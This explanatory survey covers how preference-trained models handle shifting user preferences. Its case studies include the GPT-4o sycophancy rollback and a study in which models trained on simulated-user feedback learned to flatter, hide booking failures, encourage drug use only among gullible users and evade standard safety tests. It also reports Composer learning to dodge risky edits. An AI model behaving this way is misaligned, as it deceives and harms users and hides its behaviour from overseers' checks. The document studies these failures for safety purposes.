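The benefit of robustness can disappear quickly as the radius grows. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on a different benchmark. On average, the ordinary reward model picked the better response 72.3% of the time. The robust one did so 72.9% of the time at a radius of 0.2, but only 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0. The best average gain was about as large as the standard error. At that radius of 0.2, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions.

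Their robust DPO did better, raising accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. Accuracy also rose on comparisons like those in the training data, so part of the gain may have come from better training in general rather than protection against a shift.

Xu and colleagues simulated a change in taste. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on preferences weighted 90% towards text expressing fear and 10% towards text expressing anger, then shifted the preferences towards anger. Plain DPO did best near the original mixture but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while the robust versions stayed stable. Sahu and Wells repeated this test with their own methods and found the chi-squared version the most stable.

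Xu and colleagues also reported large gains on a public set of language model benchmarks. Jian and Yang's later results on the same set make those gains less convincing. Both groups trained the same 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, though with different settings. The table shows scores in percent.

| Training | Following instructions | Maths | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62 | 3 | 44 |
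| Robust DPO with a KL set, Xu and colleagues | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| Plain DPO, Jian and Yang | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 |
| Robust DPO, Jian and Yang | 79.6 | 20.7 | 38.0 |

The robust model in the second row performs about as well as the plain one in the third, so much of its apparent advantage may come from comparison with a weak baseline. The robust model also scored eight points lower than that baseline on multi-step reasoning.

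Jian and Yang tested simultaneous shifts in groups, prompts and labels on the emotion data. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, plain DPO predicted 82.6% of preferences correctly, the Wasserstein version from Xu and colleagues 84.2%, and the three-part method 85.3%. Without a shift, the Wasserstein version was two percentage points less accurate than plain DPO, while the three-part method was no less accurate. But with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, plain DPO beat the Wasserstein version even under the combined shift, by 87.4% to 86.7%. A company therefore cannot assume that a robust method that helps one model will help another.

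Allowing for wrong labels can make a model perform worse when the labels are right. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model for a simulation based on data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that gives mothers health advice by phone. The model turned instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into reward functions for deciding whom health workers should call. The researchers used another language model to compare the results with those of reward functions in the training data. With clean labels, plain DPO won 55.0% of the time and the robust method 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences reversed, plain DPO won 45.0% and the robust method 63.9%. The robust method did much better with noisy labels than with clean ones, which robustness does not explain, so these figures may vary a lot between runs.

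On general chat data, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the same method helped mainly under extreme noise. With 30% of preferences reversed, it won at most 27.8% of comparisons, against 28.2% for plain DPO, although the paper's text describes it as better at every noise level on this measure. With 60% reversed, it won up to 24.1%, against 21.8%. At that level, each training pair is more likely than not to favour the worse response, so a method that learns less from the preferences has an advantage.

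*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-squared sets to short spans of a response, partly because earlier robust methods tend to be too cautious or too slow.

### Giving old preferences less weight

A company with dated comparisons can use the dates directly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each comparison's DPO loss by

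γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present, t is the period in which someone made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. (This γ discounts the past, while the discount factor in an MDP discounts the future.) With γ = 0.95, a comparison counts half as much as one made about 14 periods later.

If preferences reverse after 80 of 100 periods with equal amounts of data, plain DPO gives the old preferences 80% of the weight, so it mostly learns preferences that users no longer hold. Discounting older data by a factor of γ = 0.95 per period gives the last 20 periods about 65% of the weight.

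The theory allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, but it requires data from every period and a known limit B on the total change. The recommended value is then γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters in a simplified policy. For d = 8, T = 100 and B = 2, γ is 0.95. Nobody knows B for real users, so a company would have to choose γ by testing different values on past data.

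Son and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one test, they randomly assigned comparisons to 100 periods and labelled them with one reward model before a chosen point and another after it. When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard ones. When it reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, the methods were about equally accurate. When there was no change, the new method matched plain DPO.

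In another test, preferences moved gradually from American opinions on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method predicted more than 60% of choices correctly, compared with about 55% for plain DPO. Adding the date to each prompt helped little.

In a third test, on helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a company would not know. A small synthetic experiment suggests the exact value may not matter much, since any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy.

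The method estimates people's current preferences, whereas SPIN, described earlier, is meant to forecast future ones. After training, the model stays fixed while preferences continue to change.

### How close are these tests to live users?

None of these experiments followed real users over time. The researchers simulated shifts by changing the weights of two emotions, replacing words with synonyms, reversing labels or switching from one reward model to another. The opinion data are closer to real disagreement between people, but the researchers invented the gradual move from one country's views to another's. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

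Simulated shifts show whether a method works when the change has the form its designers expected. Real users may change their questions, their standards and their willingness to give feedback all at once. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the shifts a method covers depend on the type of set as well as its radius, and that labels can be systematically wrong. For example, if most annotators reward confident answers over correct ones, small changes around their choices will not reveal the mistake.

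A company could run a more realistic test on its own records by training on comparisons collected through June and measuring accuracy on those from July to December. Repeating this with data from several years would show how much preferences usually change in six months and which radius or value of γ would have worked best. The test should also include the model already in use, because a method can beat plain DPO under a shift and still do worse than that model.

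### Preferences that the model changes

None of the methods above accounts for a model that changes what its users prefer. The uncertainty set is built around past data and does not depend on which policy the developer chooses. If the model's influence leaves preferences inside the set, the bound on the loss still holds, but training does not discourage that influence. Sahu and Wells collect new responses from the current policy in each round, but they score them with a given reward function, so the scores would not reflect a change in users' preferences.

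Suppose 50% of users prefer flattering answers at release, and a year of using the model raises this to 70%. A developer who retrains on recent comparisons will make the model more flattering, and giving old preferences less weight will speed this up. Son and colleagues attribute drift to outside causes such as new information and social trends, and they treat present preferences as the ones that matter most. They mention work by Carroll and coauthors on other targets, including the preferences people had at the start. A developer who suspects that the model is changing its users would need to keep some comparisons from release and test each new version against them.

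## What has happened when products were trained on users' reactions?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. It had made the model sycophantic, meaning the model told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release, but none of the checks stopped it.

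### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also used fresher data and changed the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

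Small effects can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three changes shift the scores towards the flattering one by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 points. Any one change leaves the plain answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

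OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

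The fallback was sound in the sense discussed earlier, because the old version had served the same users only days before, so its record was up to date, and the prompt change gave some protection during the slower switch. But OpenAI used it only after the public had been exposed to the new model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model could not undo anything they had done on the new one's advice.

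Conversations already under way may have stayed somewhat flattering too, because an older model that takes over a conversation full of flattery could copy that style. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a Meta chat model trained with a reward that did not take emojis into account. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model copied the style of earlier turns.

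### Which test could have caught it?

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model. The test counted thumbs-up ratings and similar signs of approval, and the update won that approval in the wrong way.

A direct test for sycophancy looks like the best candidate. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same bad business plan, presented as the user's own, and counted how often each praised it. The company had research projects on related problems but had not yet made them part of its release process. It has since said it is adding sycophancy tests.

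The expert testers had felt that something was off without such a test. OpenAI now says it will block a release over this kind of concern even when the A/B results are good. That rule would have stopped the April update, but it will also stop some harmless updates because testers will sometimes be wrong.

OpenAI also plans to let volunteers try some updates before release. This may help if staff read what the volunteers write, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot may not resemble those who ask it for advice in a crisis. The company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in its reward signals. That would require a longer test, because nobody can measure long-term satisfaction in a few days.

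### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown in simulation that training on user approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users and received the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the researchers then used to retrain it.

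The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it agreed. It learned to encourage them.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
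- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice chats. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

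Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable in this way. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged drug use only among them. It still targeted them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

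To see why training leads to this, suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 0.9 and harmful encouragement 0.3, while the other 2% rate honest advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.886 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.312 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 0.900 |

The targeted policy has the highest average rating, so a safety test on average ratings would, given enough data, approve it over the honest one. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one with an exploitable user, but would then have to recognise a problem in perhaps two of the 100.

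### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. The tests were also poor at detecting the behaviour, since training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

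They then had a second language model veto harmful conversations before training. This worked better but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Users would soon discover a missing booking, but they might never realise that the chatbot had hidden an error by talking them out of the trip.

The veto failed partly because the judge could not detect the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice tasks. In the therapy and political tasks, the veto removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers tried four versions of the veto, including stricter scoring and using the rejected conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly best.

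When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

These experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in practice. The researchers chose the settings and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they describe the advice task as unrealistic. They also cite a study with real people, by Wen and coauthors, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging them.

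Later evidence from live products, including GPT-4o and Cursor's coding model Composer, shows milder versions of the same problem. Composer learned to issue broken commands, and Jackson and colleagues report that it also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Like the booking chatbot, it learned to avoid tasks rather than risk failing at them. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. None of these product accounts reports a test for whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

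### Whose preferences count?

A chatbot could make someone sincerely satisfied by persuading them to like what it does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about health than when it encourages good habits. Alice ends up happy with her diet, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

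Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to describe such cases by adding a variable θ for everything about a person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can get different scores depending on θ. The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) cover changes in both the person and the situation.

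Suppose a company wants to replace its old feed with one full of outrage. Users currently rate a week of the old feed 5 and a week of the new one 1. After one week of the new feed, their taste changes permanently, and they would rate the old feed 2 and the new one 8. The totals over ten weeks, without discounting, are as follows.

| Preferences used to judge | Old feed | New feed | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
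| Users' original preferences throughout | 50 | 10 | Old |
| The changed preferences throughout | 20 | 80 | New |
| Those held in each week | 50 | 73 | New |
| Those held at the end | 50 | 80 | New |

The new feed easily meets the "no worse" standard of safe policy improvement when judged by the changed preferences, but falls 40 points short when judged by the original ones. More data will not settle whether it meets the standard, because every number in the table is already exact.

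Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the third row, since they add up reactions as they occur. Chatbots are usually trained from human comparisons, which is closer to the fourth row because people judge a response after it has affected them. Both favour the new feed, so both reward the system for changing people. The new feed is also the performatively optimal policy.

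The third row is less reliable than it looks because it adds scores from people with different tastes as if they used the same scale. If the changed users give higher numbers to everything, and a fair conversion would halve their scores, the new feed's total falls from 73 to 37 and the old feed scores higher. The first two rows avoid this problem because each uses a single set of preferences.

Planning over a shorter period sometimes removes the incentive to influence people. In this example, the new feed's total is lower over two weeks (9 against 10) but higher over three (17 against 15). In other cases, planning further ahead may help a system avoid clickbait, which gets more clicks today but reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait.

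### Is there a safe definition of "no worse"?

Judging everything by people's original preferences can trap them, even though it seems cautious. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what they want, the system should, under this rule, keep them believing even if they start to have doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that follows his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

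The paper compares eight objectives. Some evaluate a policy using the preferences people would have developed without the system, and others rule out policies that change how people's preferences develop. Every objective either allows influence that seems wrong in some example or is so cautious that the system may do almost nothing.

The most cautious of the eight calls a policy unambiguously desirable if

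EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under the reward function for θ. The system then chooses a policy from this group that no other member improves on for one θ without doing worse for another. This resembles Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret, with sets of preferences taking the place of environments.

If inaction means keeping the old feed, the outrage feed fails because it scores 10 under users' original preferences, while the old feed scores 50. A redesign would pass if users rated it 6 a week under their original tastes and 3 a week after their tastes changed, since both scores are higher than the old feed's. In many cases, though, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

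The choice of baseline also matters. Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with the system not acting, while a company would normally compare it with the product already in use. If that product has been changing people's tastes for years, a policy can pass the company's test and still be worse than having no system, by some of those people's preferences.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which preferences deserve priority. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist who then welcomes conspiracy content. In another, it can nudge a tired woman to exercise, which she resents when tired and welcomes when energetic. Carroll and colleagues give the two cases the same states, actions and rewards, yet many people would object to the first and accept the second. Choosing which preferences to prioritise therefore requires a judgement, and a company that trains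 on user reactions has already made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

### Watch time and new videos at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) contains one of the most detailed published comparisons of user signals with a learned reward. It describes a recommender that picks videos with a single large model. One version of the training uses people's behavior. For each video, the program compares how long the user watched with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length, so that long videos don't have an automatic advantage. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, videos that the user marked as disliked count as −1, and the program ignores the rest.

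The other version uses a reward model that combines several goals into one score. Kuaishou tested each version, and a combination of the two, against its previous recommender. These are the results in its main app.

| Change from previous system | Reward model | User signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Time watching videos | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
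| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Each version mostly improved what its reward measured. Users spent slightly more time in the app with the version trained on watch-time signals, and commented far more with the version trained on the reward model. The differences in time are small and the published table has no margins of error, so the clearest finding is that the choice of reward changed what people did with the app.

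The effect also depended on which system had chosen the videos users reacted to. Comments fell by 5.0% when the team trained only on reactions to the older system's choices, but rose by 6.4% when it added reactions to the new model's own choices. This fits the difficulty with off-policy data described earlier, and it gives companies a reason to release a model early and learn from users' reactions to it.

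The final version went to 5% of traffic for a week. Time in the app rose by 0.47%, and by 0.74% in a lighter version of the app. The new model handled only part of the requests in this 5% group. In a separate 1% group where it handled all requests, comments in the main app rose by 29%, but views of new videos without an established audience fell by 45% there and by 37% in the lighter app.

That fall most affects the people who make new videos, whose interests the reward leaves out. A 1% test also understates the problem, because new videos can still find viewers in the other 99% of traffic. After a full release, they would no longer have that other traffic and some of their makers might stop posting, which the team calls a critical challenge.

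### How Meta uses signals from its chat characters

Meta has been more reluctant to train directly on user signals. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare pairs of replies. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, and found several biases in them:

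- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and good night, so the predictor favours flattery.
- They seldom reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later.
- Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings, so the predictor can score the kind of chat instead of the quality of the reply.
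- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already was before the latest reply.

The team therefore uses two of these predictors only to help select good replies as training examples, and keeps them out of direct reinforcement learning. This limits how far the model can exploit the predictors' mistakes.

Kuaishou's team, in contrast, argues that real user feedback avoids the problem of a policy exploiting errors in its reward. The two findings are compatible because Kuaishou's program scores recorded reactions to videos that people watched, while Meta's predictors score replies that nobody has read yet. A chatbot can write almost anything, so training can lead it to replies that a predictor overrates. Recorded reactions avoid that error, but they don't show whether watching for longer was good for the person.

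Before release, each Meta model goes through offline tests and must pass automated safety checks and a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Meta then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with about 10% of traffic on each version. Of the eight models released after the public launch, seven increased engagement.

Version 12, the exception, is the most informative. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The one trained on internal conversations did so only 44% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. It now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. That limit is based on only a handful of releases, but the check is easy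 to run and could stop a bad model before any user sees it.

### More use is not always a benefit

Meta reports gains of up to 8.8% in "breadth", the average share of periods in which people used the characters, and up to 19.4% in "depth", the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Depth can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 50 people chat for 10 minutes a week and another 50 for 50 minutes, for an average of 30. If 20 of the light users leave, the average among those who remain rises 17%, to 35, although total use falls. Breadth would fall in that case, so both figures are needed to interpret the result.

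Even a real rise in use can have more than one explanation. Someone who chats with a character for an extra hour may be enjoying it, or may be lonely and sleeping less. Meta's main list of response measures includes positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60% of replies, and preachy tone, which fell. Both changes could be improvements, but we would also expect them if the model were becoming more flattering, and the list has no measure of flattery. Neither Meta nor Kuaishou reports a direct measure of whether people were better off.

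A company could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had spent time on the product. But if the product has changed what they want, their answers will reflect their new preferences. It would help to ask new users how much they hope to use the product and what for, then compare their later use with those answers. The original preferences need not always take priority, but the company would know when users' behavior differs from them.

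### Coding assistants

Software gives clearer feedback, because bad code tends to fail. Even so, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that most coding agents learn from users only after a delay, from logs of past sessions. At least two of Cursor's models are exceptions.

The first is Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). To avoid annoying programmers, Cursor trained the model to stay silent when they are unlikely to accept a suggestion, instead of taking the usual approach of adding a filter that hides such suggestions. For example, if the reward is 3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for silence, making a suggestion has a higher expected reward than silence only when the chance of acceptance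 is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML.

Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the gain in acceptance rate came from removing suggestions they did not want. This result is closer to a benefit for users than extra time in an app would be, since the model interrupted them less and helped them about as often.

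The second is Composer, which carries out longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test, its edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Each new version must first pass a set of tests for serious regressions. But new versions can come as often as every five hours, so about 33 more could be released before a seven-day test like Meta's finished. Such frequent retraining leaves little chance to catch slow effects, such as code that works at first but is hard to maintain a year later.

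GitHub releases its Copilot models more gradually. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company tries new models with its own developers and outside partners, asks experts in particular programming languages to judge the results, and then runs A/B tests. One measure is how many of the suggested characters users accept and keep. Keeping code is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, although people also keep code with bugs they have not found.

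Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, because they are trying to get something done and will complain if it fails. This is plausible for a programmer whose code doesn't run, but much less so for someone who wants reassurance. In the GPT-4o test, the users approved.
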